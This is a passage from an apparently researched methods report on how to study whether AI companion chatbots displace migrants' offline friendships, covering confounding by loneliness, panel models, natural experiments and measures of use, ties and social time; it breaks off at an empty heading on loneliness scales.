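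Some women used ChatGPT for what friends or relatives had once done. In Tunisia, Rahma had talked over her worries with her sister or close friends over coffee. After more than six months in Dubai, she had no close friends there, so she lay in bed at night and told ChatGPT about her day. She said, "I feel like this little robot loves me!" Another woman liked that on sleepless nights she could share her thoughts without waking friends or family.

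Rahma lost her coffees by moving, before she turned to the chatbot for comfort, so the chatbot didn't displace them. It may have discouraged her from looking for friends in Dubai, but the interview can't show that. The second woman may have replaced some late-night calls with the chatbot, though she might otherwise have lain awake without calling anyone.

Others found the chatbot a poor substitute. Salma, a Sudanese lecturer in Oman, turned to it when she missed her family, but "felt even more lonely" once she noticed she was sitting alone in her living room talking to a robot. Zahra, a research assistant, gradually switched to Reddit because she preferred strangers' first-hand experiences. Several women complained about long, generic answers. They were using ChatGPT 3.5, and newer models converse much more naturally, so some of their objections may no longer apply.

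The women's professional jobs and good English also set them apart from many labour migrants in the Gulf. Domestic workers who live in their employer's home, for example, may have much less freedom to meet people and less privacy to talk to a chatbot.

International students in the United States seem to use chatbots mainly for practical help. Nourian, Callis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 60 students and interviewed 14 for *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI*. The students preferred AI for immediate tasks and people for the more personal parts of adapting to a new country. They also worried that what they told a chatbot could affect their visas. This worry might lead students with insecure status to avoid using chatbots for company, or to hide that use from researchers.

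Even practical help from AI could reduce or increase students' contact with other people. Nourian and colleagues didn't track what students would have done without AI, so their study can't show which happened.

When Xu and colleagues asked eight international students in Eindhoven to design a chatbot, several wanted one that would introduce them to people. One student imagined asking it how to make friends and receiving a link to a WhatsApp group for others who had asked the same question. Other suggestions included pairing newcomers with more senior students. These designs aim to augment offline ties, but the workshops produced only sketches, so nobody knows whether such a chatbot would work.

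Xiao and Calvo's proposal for East Asian migrants also has no data on contact, but it suggests another source of selection. They explain that some migrants may hide distress from relatives to avoid losing face or becoming a burden, which could make a chatbot easier to confide in. They also cite Folk and colleagues, who found that East Asian students were more open to social chatbots than students of European background, partly because they were more inclined to see technology as humanlike. If migrants from one region use companions more and also have fewer compatriots nearby, researchers who pool migrants from several regions could mistake a regional difference in offline contact for an effect of the companion.

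## How can earlier loneliness be separated from an effect of use?

Researchers can partly separate earlier loneliness from an effect of use by comparing heavy and light users of companion AI who were equally lonely beforehand. This works only if they measured loneliness well, and it does not account for other causes they did not record. Better evidence comes from cases where something unrelated to loneliness, such as a coin toss or a server failure, changes how much people use a companion.

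### A diagram and a regression

Earlier loneliness can lead to companion AI use, because lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion. It can also lead to later loneliness, because loneliness tends to persist. Researchers want to measure the effect of use on later loneliness, but there may be no such effect.

Even if it doesn't exist, use and later loneliness will be correlated, because earlier loneliness contributes to both. The lagged-outcome regression that HomeNet's researchers used is meant to remove this correlation:

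later loneliness = *b* × use + *c* × earlier loneliness + *g* × other measured characteristics + error

The coefficient *b* can be read as the effect of use only if the regression includes everything that influences both use and later loneliness and researchers have measured those things accurately.

To study displacement, researchers would need to regress later contact with people on chatbot use, controlling for earlier contact and earlier loneliness. Having little earlier contact or being lonely could lead someone to a chatbot and also reduce their later contact.

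### How measurement error creates a false effect

Suppose companions have no effect on loneliness, and people's true loneliness at the start correlates .30 with how much they later use a companion and .60 with their true loneliness at the second survey. Use will then correlate .18 (.30 × .60) with later loneliness, entirely because of earlier loneliness. If researchers could measure loneliness perfectly, the regression would give a *b* of exactly zero.

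Now suppose that their loneliness scale has a reliability of .54 in both surveys, the same as the alpha of HomeNet's three questions. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people, and the rest is random error. The error shrinks all three correlations:

- **Earlier loneliness and use:** .30 × √.54 = .220
- **Use and later loneliness:** .18 × √.54 = .132
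- **Earlier and later loneliness:** .60 × .54 = .324

For standardised variables, the regression coefficient for use is

*b* = (.132 − .220 × .324) / (1 − .220²) ≈ .06

The noisy loneliness score accounts for only about .07 of the .13 correlation between use and later loneliness, and the regression wrongly attributes the rest to use. If the score's reliability is .90, this false effect is about .02. The table shows how the false effect varies with reliability and with how strongly lonely people are drawn to companions, with the stability of true loneliness still at .60.

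| Reliability of the loneliness scale | False effect if true loneliness correlates .10 with use | If it correlates .20 | If it correlates .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .54 | .02 | .04 | .06 |
| .70 | .02 | .03 | .05 |
| .80 | .01 | .02 | .03 |
| .90 | .01 | .01 | .02 |

A poor loneliness scale does not create a false effect of use if true loneliness is unrelated to use. Scale quality therefore matters more in studies such as *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, where loneliness predicted later chatbot use, than in HomeNet, where it did not predict internet use. HomeNet could have missed a true correlation of .20 between loneliness and use, but even that would have produced a false effect of only about .04.

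A larger sample makes the problem worse. At a reliability of .54, the false effect of .06 would be statistically significant about 14% of the time with 169 people and about 84% of the time with 2,000. Westfall and Yarkoni explain in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016) that a larger study has more power to detect any association, including one that exists only because the control variable is measured unreliably.

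Westfall and Yarkoni's main example concerns ice cream and drownings. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more of them drown in swimming pools, so the two are correlated (.49 in simulated data for 120 days). Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation. But if researchers instead control for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of .40, a correlation of .33 remains. After this adjustment, ice cream sales still seemed to predict drownings in 92% of 10,000 simulations. A single question about loneliness may be about as noisy as the heat ratings, since Westfall and Yarkoni consider .40 fairly typical for one item in psychology.

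They recommend structural equation models, which estimate the true score behind several imperfect questions and use that as the control. Such a model would remove the false effect in the example above if the errors were random, but it would not help if the questions missed the same part of loneliness each time. For example, a migrant might have plenty of company but nobody who speaks her language, and a scale with no question about this would miss it in every survey.

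### The cross-lagged panel model

The lagged-outcome regression estimates an effect in one direction. A cross-lagged panel model estimates both directions at once, with two equations for each survey after the first:

loneliness now = *c* × loneliness last time + *b* × use last time + error

use now = *d* × use last time + *a* × loneliness last time + error

As in the HomeNet model, *b* is meant to capture the effect of use, and *a* is meant to capture selection into use. Researchers need only two surveys to fit this model. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 studies of two-way relationships, more than 90% of which used the model.

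The main weakness of controlling for a single earlier loneliness score is that the score does not fully capture stable differences between people. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* cites research in which adolescents' social competence and psychological health predicted their online activities seven years later. A shy person may be lonelier than average and chat more than average for years, without either causing the other.

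Suppose that half the variation in loneliness scores comes from stable differences between people, and the other half changes at random from one survey to the next. The same is true of companion use. People's stable levels of loneliness and use correlate .50, but neither ever affects the other. The correlation between use and loneliness will be .25, whether researchers measure them in the same survey or in different ones, and loneliness will correlate .50 with itself from one survey to the next. The model then gives

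*b* = (.25 − .25 × .50) / (1 − .25²) ≈ .13

By symmetry, *a* is also .13. It would look as if loneliness drove people to chatbots and chatbots made them lonelier, when neither had happened. This resembles the measurement-error problem, because one survey is a noisy measure of how lonely somebody usually is. Effects in both directions in a cross-lagged model are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

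Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, used simulations to show how stable differences produce such spurious results. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested the model on real data, using randomly chosen pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study. The variables in each pair only had to correlate between .20 and .70 at a single point in time. The model found significant "causal" effects in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. Some of those pairs may have been causally related, but a significant result is weak evidence of causation when the model almost always produces one.

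### Comparing people with their own usual level

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which Hamaker and colleagues proposed as an alternative, first splits each score into three parts:

loneliness score = average for everyone in that survey + the person's stable difference from that average + the person's deviation in that survey

It splits use in the same way, then relates only the deviations to each other:

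loneliness deviation now = *c* × loneliness deviation last time + *b* × use deviation last time + error

use deviation now = *d* × use deviation last time + *a* × loneliness deviation last time + error

Suppose Marta usually scores 10 points above the average on a loneliness scale, and in June she scores 16 points above it. Her deviation in June is 6 points. A positive *b* would mean that people tend to be lonelier than usual after periods when they chatted more than usual. In the shyness example, the model would correctly show no effect in either direction, because all the association came from stable differences between people.

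The model needs at least three surveys. In the review that Usami cites, 39% of the studies had only two and so could not have used it. There are also several objections to the model, some of them especially serious in studies of migrants.

#### Shared events that last

The random intercept removes only stable causes. In *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 people whose scores on two variables never affected each other. Both scores depended on a shared state, such as a health problem, that partly persisted from one survey to the next. The model produced false effects, which grew as the state became more persistent or influenced the scores more strongly. Unemployment could produce the same pattern, because a newcomer who is out of work for eight months might be lonelier and chat more with a companion AI than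 usual in two or three surveys in a row.

Sorjonen and colleagues suggest checking an effect by reversing the time order in the analysis. If you add stones to a container, it gets heavier. Among containers that end up at the same weight, those that received more stones must have been lighter before. So a real effect should change sign when researchers use the supposed cause to predict the earlier outcome while holding the later one constant. They tested this on data from 1,856 Dutch teenagers, in which higher self-esteem seemed to reduce emotional eating a year later, with a coefficient of −.12. A real effect should have made the reversed coefficient positive, but it was also −.12, so they concluded that the original effect might be an artefact.

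The check is useful, but chatbot use can have a small real effect even when the check fails. If loneliness and use are strongly correlated within each survey for other reasons, that correlation can largely determine the reversed coefficient.

#### People who change at different speeds

Usami points out that the model assumes people's expected scores move in parallel, which newcomers' scores are unlikely to do. Suppose one woman learns the language quickly, and over a year her weekly contacts rise from four to ten while her weekly hours with the chatbot fall from six to one. Another woman stays at four contacts and six hours throughout. Compared with her own average, the first woman had fewer contacts when she chatted more. This could appear in the model as an effect of the chatbot, even though her progress with the language caused it.

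#### Effects that the model removes

If someone chats with a companion every evening throughout a study, her use stays at its usual level, so any harm it does becomes part of her stable difference from other people, which the model excludes. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, make the general point that within-person comparisons can miss an effect if people's behaviour hardly varies during the study, or if the effect takes longer than the study lasts. Losing friends could plausibly take that long.

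The model can also miss quick effects, such as a dinner skipped the same evening, because it relates use in one survey to contact in the next. Rohrer and Murayama warn that such same-period effects also bias the lagged estimates.

#### Errors in the scores

Random measurement error still biases the random-intercept model, because the model treats this error as part of a person's deviation. A related model, STARTS, separates measurement error from real change, but Usami reports that it needs at least four surveys, and perhaps around ten, for stable estimates.

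#### Which model is better?

Researchers still disagree about which model to use. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, favours models that include stable traits. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that adjusting for measured characteristics is often a reasonable alternative, and that a blanket rule to add random intercepts is premature. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, describes another defence of the older cross-lagged panel model, that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences between people rather than temporary ups and downs.

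The choice depends partly on which assumption is more plausible. According to *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (2022), one approach assumes that researchers have measured every confounder, while the other adjusts for stable unmeasured factors by making assumptions about the form of the confounding. For companion AI, the random-intercept model is probably better if there are enough surveys, because shyness and homesickness are hard to measure fully. Fitting both models would still be worthwhile. If their results differ, likely reasons include stable differences between people and slow effects.

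### When loneliness is both a cause and a result of use

The problem is harder if loneliness leads people to use AI companions and that use also changes their loneliness. Suppose researchers want to know how companion use in spring and in autumn affects contact with people in December, and they measure loneliness in summer. People who are lonely in summer may use a companion more in autumn and see fewer people in December, so summer loneliness is a confounder for autumn use. But it may also be a result of spring use. Leaving it out of the analysis would bias the estimate for autumn use, while holding it constant would remove any effect that spring use had by making people lonelier.

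Suppose 100 of 200 newcomers use a companion AI in spring, and that users and non-users were alike beforehand. By summer, 60 of the users are lonely, compared with 40 of the non-users, because the companion made some users lonelier. In autumn, 75% of those who were lonely in summer use a companion, as do 25% of the others. This autumn use has no effect on anyone. In December, those who were lonely in summer see four people a week, and the rest see eight.

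| Summer loneliness | Autumn use | People | Contacts a week in December | Weight | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Yes | 75 | 4 | 1 / .75 = 1.33 | 100 |
| Lonely | No | 25 | 4 | 1 / .25 = 4 | 100 |
| Not lonely | Yes | 25 | 8 | 1 / .25 = 4 | 100 |
| Not lonely | No | 75 | 8 | 1 / .75 = 1.33 | 100 |

Without adjustment, autumn users average five contacts and non-users seven, which looks like displacement. Holding summer loneliness constant reduces the estimated effect of autumn use to zero, which is correct, but it also wrongly reduces the estimated effect of spring use to zero. Spring users average 5.6 contacts in December (60% see four people and 40% see eight) and spring non-users average 6.4, so the true effect of spring use is −0.8 contacts.

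A marginal structural model can estimate the effects of both autumn and spring use correctly because it weights people instead of holding loneliness constant. Each person's weight is one divided by the probability of their actual use or non-use, given their history. A lonely person who had a one-in-four chance of not using a companion in autumn, and didn't use one, counts four times. After weighting, half of the lonely people and half of the others are autumn users, so summer loneliness no longer predicts autumn use. Autumn users and non-users both average six contacts, while spring users still average 5.6 and spring non-users 6.4.

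The researchers can then fit a simple equation to the weighted data:

expected contacts = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × spring use + *β*₂ × autumn use + *β*₃ × spring use × autumn use

In this example, *β*₀ is 6.4, *β*₁ is −0.8, and the other two coefficients are zero. *Effect Estimate of Time-varying Social Support and Trust*, a Japanese study of mothers, used an equation of this form to separate the effects of lacking support during pregnancy, two and a half years after the birth, and at both times. It also used weights to account for mothers who dropped out.

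Another method, the g-formula, models how the confounders and outcome develop over time, then simulates the outcome under different histories of exposure. *Loneliness patterns across time and subsequent risk of psychotic experiences* used it to compare adolescents who were lonely at 12, at 14, at both ages or at neither. A study of companion AI could use it to compare a year of nightly use with a year of no use.

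Rohrer and Murayama consider marginal structural models particularly promising and say psychologists have made little use of them so far. But the models' weights balance only what researchers have measured. They cannot correct for job losses between surveys that nobody records, and if the loneliness scale is noisy, people with equal scores will still differ in true loneliness. The method also needs both users and non-users of companions among people with each kind of history. If only one in a hundred of the loneliest newcomers avoided chatbots, that person would get a weight of 100, and the result could depend heavily on how many friends she happened to see.

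### Inviting people at random

An encouragement design avoids the need to measure loneliness accurately, because a coin toss is unrelated to how lonely people are. Researchers randomly invite some people to use a companion, then compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not, whether or not people accepted. They can then estimate the effect of use itself as

effect of use = difference in contact between the groups / difference in the share who used a companion

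Suppose 60% of the invited group use a companion, compared with 20% of the other group. Across all members, the invited group averages 5.8 contacts a week and the other group averages 6.0. Dividing the difference in contacts (−0.2) by the difference in use (0.4) gives an estimated effect of half a contact fewer per week.

This calculation needs three assumptions besides random assignment. The invitation must change companion use, and it must not lead anyone to use a companion less. It must also affect contact only through use, which would be false if it came with free mobile data that people also used to ring their friends.

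In HomeNet's second study, the free offer raised access by only ten percentage points. To estimate the effect of access, researchers would have had to divide the difference in outcomes between invited and uninvited people by 0.1, which multiplies any error in that difference by ten. If invited people had exaggerated their weekly contacts by 0.05 on average, the estimate would have been off by half a contact per week.

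The result also applies only to people whose use depends on the invitation. It doesn't directly show the effect on people so lonely that they would have downloaded the app anyway, who may be the ones researchers worry about most. To study established users, researchers could randomly offer payments for cutting down, much as Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI. This may also be easier to justify ethically than inviting people to start, since the French participants asked to chat ended the month lonelier than the control group.

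### Outages, updates and laws

A natural experiment uses an event outside the researchers' control that changes some people's use for reasons unrelated to their loneliness. Such events can affect attached users who would never volunteer to give up their companion.

#### Outages

If a companion app failed for a whole Tuesday evening, researchers already studying its users could compare their offline contact that evening with their contact on other Tuesdays, and with that of people using an app that kept working. The timing of the failure would have to be unrelated to people's social plans. That is likely if an engineer's mistake caused the failure, but less so if the servers failed because unusually many lonely people logged on during a public holiday.

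Outages are best suited to detecting time lost to the chatbot. An outage of one evening is too short to make a new friend, and perhaps too short to arrange dinner with an old one. Users may also switch to another chatbot.

#### Product changes

When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, researchers could have compared changes in contact among affected users with changes among users of other apps. But the update might have affected people in ways besides reducing their use. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) includes an experiment that asked companion users to imagine an update and then asked, among other things, how much they would mourn. If people do grieve after a real update, they might withdraw from their friends because they are upset, or see them more for comfort. Neither response would show how ordinary companion use affects contact.

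The closure of Character.AI may provide a larger natural experiment. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced in October that it had filed for bankruptcy and would wind down the platform if it received no suitable bid. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set an auction for 1 December and a court hearing for 3 and 4 December. Closure isn't certain. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories.

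If the platform did close, researchers could use a difference-in-differences comparison:

estimated effect of closure = change in users' contact − change in the comparison group's contact

If weekly contacts rose from 5.0 to 5.6 among users of the closed chatbot and from 7.0 to 7.3 among users of other chatbots, the estimated effect of the closure would be +0.3 contacts a week. This assumes that contact would have changed equally in both groups without the closure. That assumption is doubtful in December, because people with family nearby see more of them at Christmas, and many migrants don't have any nearby. The October announcement also gave users time to leave early, so researchers would need measurements from before the announcement.

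#### Age limits and state laws

Researchers could also use age limits to compare people just under 18 with people just over it, who should be similar except for the version of a chatbot they can use. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in November 2025. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and automatically gives a teen account to registered users whom its system detects as under 18.

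That requires nothing else relevant to change at 18, which is doubtful. Many people leave school or home around then, and refugees who arrived without their parents may lose a guardian or a place in youth accommodation. Researchers should also compare people by their real age, not by the account they received. If OpenAI's system relies on how people write or what they discuss, the adults it mistakes for teenagers may differ from other adults in ways that matter.

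Differences between US state laws may become useful too. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills introduced by August 2026. If some become law at different times, researchers could compare changes in loneliness in states that have restricted chatbots with those in states that haven't yet. The comparison would mislead if states passed laws because teenagers there were already becoming more isolated. Researchers will also learn little about adult migrants from laws that protect children.

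### Looking for bias that remains

Researchers who have only survey data can test for confounding with a negative-control outcome, which is one that companion use cannot affect but the suspected confounders can. For example, a study could ask how many relatives each migrant had in the city on arrival. If companion users had fewer, even after adjustment, the chatbot couldn't be the reason. The adjustment would have missed a difference that probably also affects later contact.

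The test assumes that the control outcome has the same causes as the real one. The number of relatives on arrival would be of little use for detecting confounding from a job loss two years later, so a study would need several controls. Finding no difference on a control would be evidence against only the kinds of confounding that control can detect.

Rohrer and Murayama also mention a method by Elwert and Pfeffer that uses future values of the supposed cause. Companion use in autumn can't have reduced contact in spring, so an association between the two suggests another explanation. With companions, though, the explanation may be that people who saw few friends in spring later turned to a chatbot. The association would then show selection into use, but not that some unmeasured factor had also biased the main estimate.

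Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. In the simplest case,

bias = effect of the confounder on contact × difference in how common it is among users and non-users

Suppose that companion users see 0.5 fewer people a week than similar non-users, and that losing a job reduces that number by three. Job loss could explain the whole gap if it were about 17 percentage points more common among users (0.5 / 3), for example 25% against 8%. Researchers can use employment records or other surveys to judge whether such a difference is plausible. For something like homesickness, they could compare the difference needed to explain the gap with the differences they found in language ability or income. The calculation assumes that the confounder has the same effect on everyone and that the other adjustments have worked.

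Researchers can also calculate whether measurement error could explain the association between use and later loneliness. Suppose the loneliness scale has a reliability of .54 and true loneliness has a stability of .60. Measurement error alone could then produce an adjusted association of .06 if true earlier loneliness correlated .30 with use. An association of .15 would be harder to dismiss, because that correlation would have to be about .60.

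## How should companion use, offline ties and loneliness be measured?

Researchers should measure companion use from logs where possible and classify it by purpose. They should measure offline ties by asking about the same named people in every survey, and loneliness with a scale of several questions that works in each participant's language. All of these measures contain errors, which are most misleading when they are larger or more common among companion users than among non-users, because they can then be mistaken for effects of use.

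### How much do people use companions?

The cheapest way to measure companion use is to ask people to recall it. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users how long they had chatted per day over the past week and offered six answers, from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. Someone whose use rose from four hours a day to seven would have given the same answer both times.

People also estimate their own media use badly. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged use, mostly of phones and social media, and found an average correlation of .38. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Overestimates and underestimates were equally common, so no standard correction would work.

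Suppose companion use has a true correlation of −.20 with time spent with people. If self-reports correlate .38 with actual use and their errors are random, researchers would see a correlation of about −.08. They would need about 1,350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 200 with perfect records of use.

Self-reports of AI use seem to have similar problems. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which 455 members of the public shared up to 90 days of browsing history. Their estimates of their AI use correlated only moderately with the use recorded there. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 people ranked eight ways of using AI for personal questions, such as asking it to make a decision or to suggest options, and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use, compared with the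 six or seven expected from guessing. Some of the mismatch may be labelling error, because the AI model that labelled the messages agreed with each human annotator on just under three-quarters of a test sample.

The thesis *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* is more favourable to self-reports, concluding that they give a workable indication of how much people use ChatGPT. But it compared groups without linking each person's answers to their log. Group averages can match even if individuals are badly wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Researchers studying displacement need to know which people use companions more, and when.

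| Measure of use | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall question | Use on any device, as the person remembers it | Brief or habitual use |
| Phone screen-time record | Minutes in each app | Purpose, and use on other devices |
| Donated chat log | The time and text of each message | Other apps, and people who refuse to donate |
| A company's own records | Use by everyone on its platform | Other apps, and users' lives offline |

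Participants can look up their chatbot use more easily than they can remember it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) asked participants to look over their chat history from the past month before estimating how many messages they sent per day. Participants could similarly open their phone's screen-time page and copy the minutes for each chatbot app. Tracking software can record use automatically, but it has gaps. Pew Research Center (2025) warned that its browsing data might miss work devices and did not cover apps outside the browser.

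#### Donated logs

Chat logs contain the most detail. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates donated full account exports, which included their messages, ChatGPT's replies, automatic chat titles and timestamps. Researchers have to estimate minutes of use from the timestamps, for example by assuming that a session ends after 30 minutes without a message.

In Europe, researchers can use data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Gummadi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 825,000 interactions from 300 users this way.

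However, many people don't donate their chat logs. Cheng and colleagues invited 139 eligible people, and 52 completed the study. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that, among established ChatGPT users who had already agreed to take part in research, those who made a further donation used it about as often as those who didn't (medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day). But people who confide in a chatbot may still be less willing to donate their logs than people who use it for recipes.

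Cheng and colleagues reduced the privacy risk by having an AI model label each message, so that participants sent the researchers only labels, timestamps and totals. But the messages still went to Google's Gemini service for labelling, which migrants may refuse if they fear that their chats could affect their visas. Software that labels messages on their own phones would be safer. A practical compromise is to collect screen-time figures from everyone and logs from volunteers, then use the logs to estimate the error in the other measures.

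### What are people using it for?

Different ways of asking about purpose give very different answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, compared three:

- **One main purpose:** 11.8% of users chose companionship.
- **Their own words:** 51.0% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "companion".
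- **Chat logs:** 92.9% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that an AI model classified as companionship.

The last figure probably overstates companionship. The donors contributed about 20 sessions each, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of sessions would find at least one "companionship" session for 64% of people who had none. The paper also reports 47.8% for donors who had not chosen companionship as their main purpose. Both figures can be right only if about six in seven donors had chosen companionship, which is unlikely when 11.8% of the whole sample did. The share of chatting time a person spends on companionship would be a better measure than whether they ever used the chatbot for it.

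Studies of newcomers need to divide AI use into more categories than most studies do. Harvard Gazette (2025) describes an analysis of nearly a million ChatGPT messages, in which personal use made up almost three-quarters of the total by mid-2025. But "personal" means anything unrelated to work, which would include translating a letter from a landlord.

A coder could classify a message as companionship if the user wants the conversation itself, for comfort or company, rather than something to use elsewhere, such as a translation or a plan.

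| What a newcomer types | Code |
|---|---|
| Asks what a letter from the immigration office means | Translation and official matters |
| Asks the chatbot to play a neighbour so she can practise small talk | Language practice |
| Asks whether to accept a colleague's invitation | Advice about people |
| Asks for a better opening to a job application | Work or study |
| Says she can't sleep and wants to talk about her day | Companionship |

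One conversation can serve several purposes. If a migrant asks for a translation of her sister's message and then writes for twenty minutes about missing her sister, the translation and the rest should get separate codes.

A study that records only total hours of chatbot use can get the direction of change in companion use wrong. Suppose that in March a woman uses ChatGPT for ten hours a week, two for company and eight for language help and paperwork. By September her German has improved and she needs only three hours of help, but she spends four hours chatting for company. Her total use has fallen to seven hours even though her companion use has doubled.

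Survey questions can use the same categories:

- *On how many of the past seven days did you use a chatbot?*
- *On the last day you used one, how many minutes did you spend on each of these: company or comfort, advice about people, language practice, translation and official matters, work or study?*

Automatic coding needs checking in every language participants use. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran classifiers for signs such as loneliness and dependence on more than three million conversations, but analysed only those in English. Language practice is especially easy to misclassify as companionship because it imitates friendly conversation. If a classifier mislabels a fifth of it this way, newcomers who are still learning the language, and so see fewer local people, will wrongly appear to be heavy companion users.

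### Which ties have people lost, gained or weakened?

A name generator asks people to list contacts and then describe each one. It can begin with activities rather than with the word "friend", which is broader in some languages than in others:

- *In the past two months, whom did you spend free time with, ask for help, or talk to about something important? Please give first names or nicknames, and leave out chatbots.*

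For each person, the questionnaire then asks:

- *Does this person live in your city, elsewhere in this country, or abroad?*
- *Do you come from the same country?*
- *How close do you feel to this person, from 1 (not close) to 5 (very close)?*
- *When did you last meet in person?*
- *How many times did you meet in the past four weeks?*

In the next survey, participants first make a new list. The researchers then ask about anyone from the old list whom the participant left off the new list, since the participant may have forgotten to name them.

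Suppose Leila, an Iranian nurse in Hamburg, names five people in March. In September she names a new colleague, Beatriz, and answers questions about the original five.

| Contact | Lives in | From Iran | Closeness, March → September | Days since last meeting, March → September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasrin, flatmate | Hamburg | Yes | 4 → 3 | 0 → 1 |
| Omid, friend | Hamburg | Yes | 3 → 1 | 10 → 120 |
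| Jonas, colleague | Hamburg | No | 3 → 2 | 5 → 40 |
| Petra, neighbour | Hamburg | No | 2 → 3 | 7 → 3 |
| Shirin, sister | Tehran | Yes | 5 → 5 | 200 → 380 |
| Beatriz, colleague | Hamburg | No | New → 3 | New → 4 |

If an offline tie is a local contact whom Leila has met in the past 60 days, she has four in March and four in September. She has lost Omid and gained Beatriz. One formula for turnover is

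turnover = (ties lost + ties gained) / (ties in the first survey + ties in the second)

which gives (1 + 1) / (4 + 4) = .25. A simple count would show no change.

Weakening is measured across the ties that survive. Leila's closeness to Nasrin and Jonas fell by one point each, and her closeness to Petra rose by one, so the average change is (−1 − 1 + 1) / 3 = −0.33. She still lives with Nasrin, so a measure of time together could miss the weakening of their friendship. Her local ties with other Iranians fell from two to one, and her other local ties rose from two to three. The questionnaire should also ask about calls, because Leila may talk to Shirin every day.

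The results depend on the cutoff. With a limit of 30 days instead of 60, Jonas would count as lost too, and turnover would be (2 + 1) / (4 + 3) = .43. Researchers should choose the cutoff before they see the data and check whether a different cutoff changes the conclusion. The date of the last meeting also depends partly on chance. Someone who sees a friend every four weeks could truthfully answer "yesterday" or "27 days ago", so it is useful to record the number of recent meetings as well.

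Repeated name generators can also create false losses. Participants learn that each name leads to five more questions, and may name fewer people next time to save effort. If heavy chatbot users find this more tedious than others do, their shorter lists will look like displacement. A limit on the number of names can hide real losses, since someone with twelve friends could lose six and still fill a list of five.

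### How many hours do people spend with others?

Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time with a single question. Its top category includes both four and six hours a day, so they could not detect a fall from six hours to four. Three other methods give more detail.

#### Time diaries

A diary covers the whole day. In Hall and colleagues' abstinence experiment, participants accounted for each four-hour block of the waking day separately. For a study of companions, the diary also needs to record who was present, whether the person was chatting with an AI at the same time, and whether any socialising was in person. Otherwise an evening spent chatting with an AI while a flatmate was in the room could count as an evening with company. Diaries rely on memory of the day. They also take effort to complete, so busy people may skip them on the days when they saw the most people.

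#### Experience sampling

In experience sampling, people report what they are doing at the moment, so the method relies less on memory. In *Quality over quantity*, participants received ten prompts a day for six days and reported whether they were alone, with familiar people such as friends and relatives, or with less familiar people. *Day-to-day Social Interactions Online and Offline* points out that repeated answers also let researchers compare each person's behaviour with what is usual for them.

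The method is imprecise for any one person. Suppose someone spends a quarter of a 15-hour day with others and answers all 60 prompts. If the answers are independent, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points, or 1.6 hours a day. Averages across hundreds of people are much more precise. However, people may ignore prompts while out with friends, which would make them look more isolated than they are.

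Participants can also record each interaction as it happens. *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context* asked 15 students to report every interaction longer than five minutes, and alternated this with prompts to recall recent interactions. Its definition of an interaction included text messaging, and required both partners to acknowledge a shared relationship and pay attention to each other. Someone attached to an AI companion might count her chats with it as interactions under this definition, so a study should record AI conversations separately.

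#### Phone sensing

Phones can record social behaviour without participants having to answer questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues used phone sensing in four studies of 926 young adults in total to record conversations, calls and text messages, among other behaviour. A phone misses a conversation if its owner leaves it in another room. It could also record a spoken conversation with an AI as one with a person, which would hide displacement among the people who talk to companions most. Matching conversation times against chatbot logs would help to correct this second error.

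*Does Your Smartphone "Know" Your Social Life?* compared all three methods over two days among 320 smartphone users. It found that many interactions appeared in only one method's data, and that phone sensing was still limited in measuring the quality of interactions. No single method can therefore be the standard for judging the others.

*Capturing the Dynamics of the Social Environment* (Langener, Stulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research that used experience sampling, phone sensing and maps of people's personal networks. Combining these methods would suit migrants well. If each prompt let Leila select Nasrin or Petra from a list of her contacts, researchers would know how many hours she spent with Iranians and with other people, without asking her to describe each person again. Participants could do this for one week every few months, which would be less tiring than a year of prompts.

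### Which loneliness scale?

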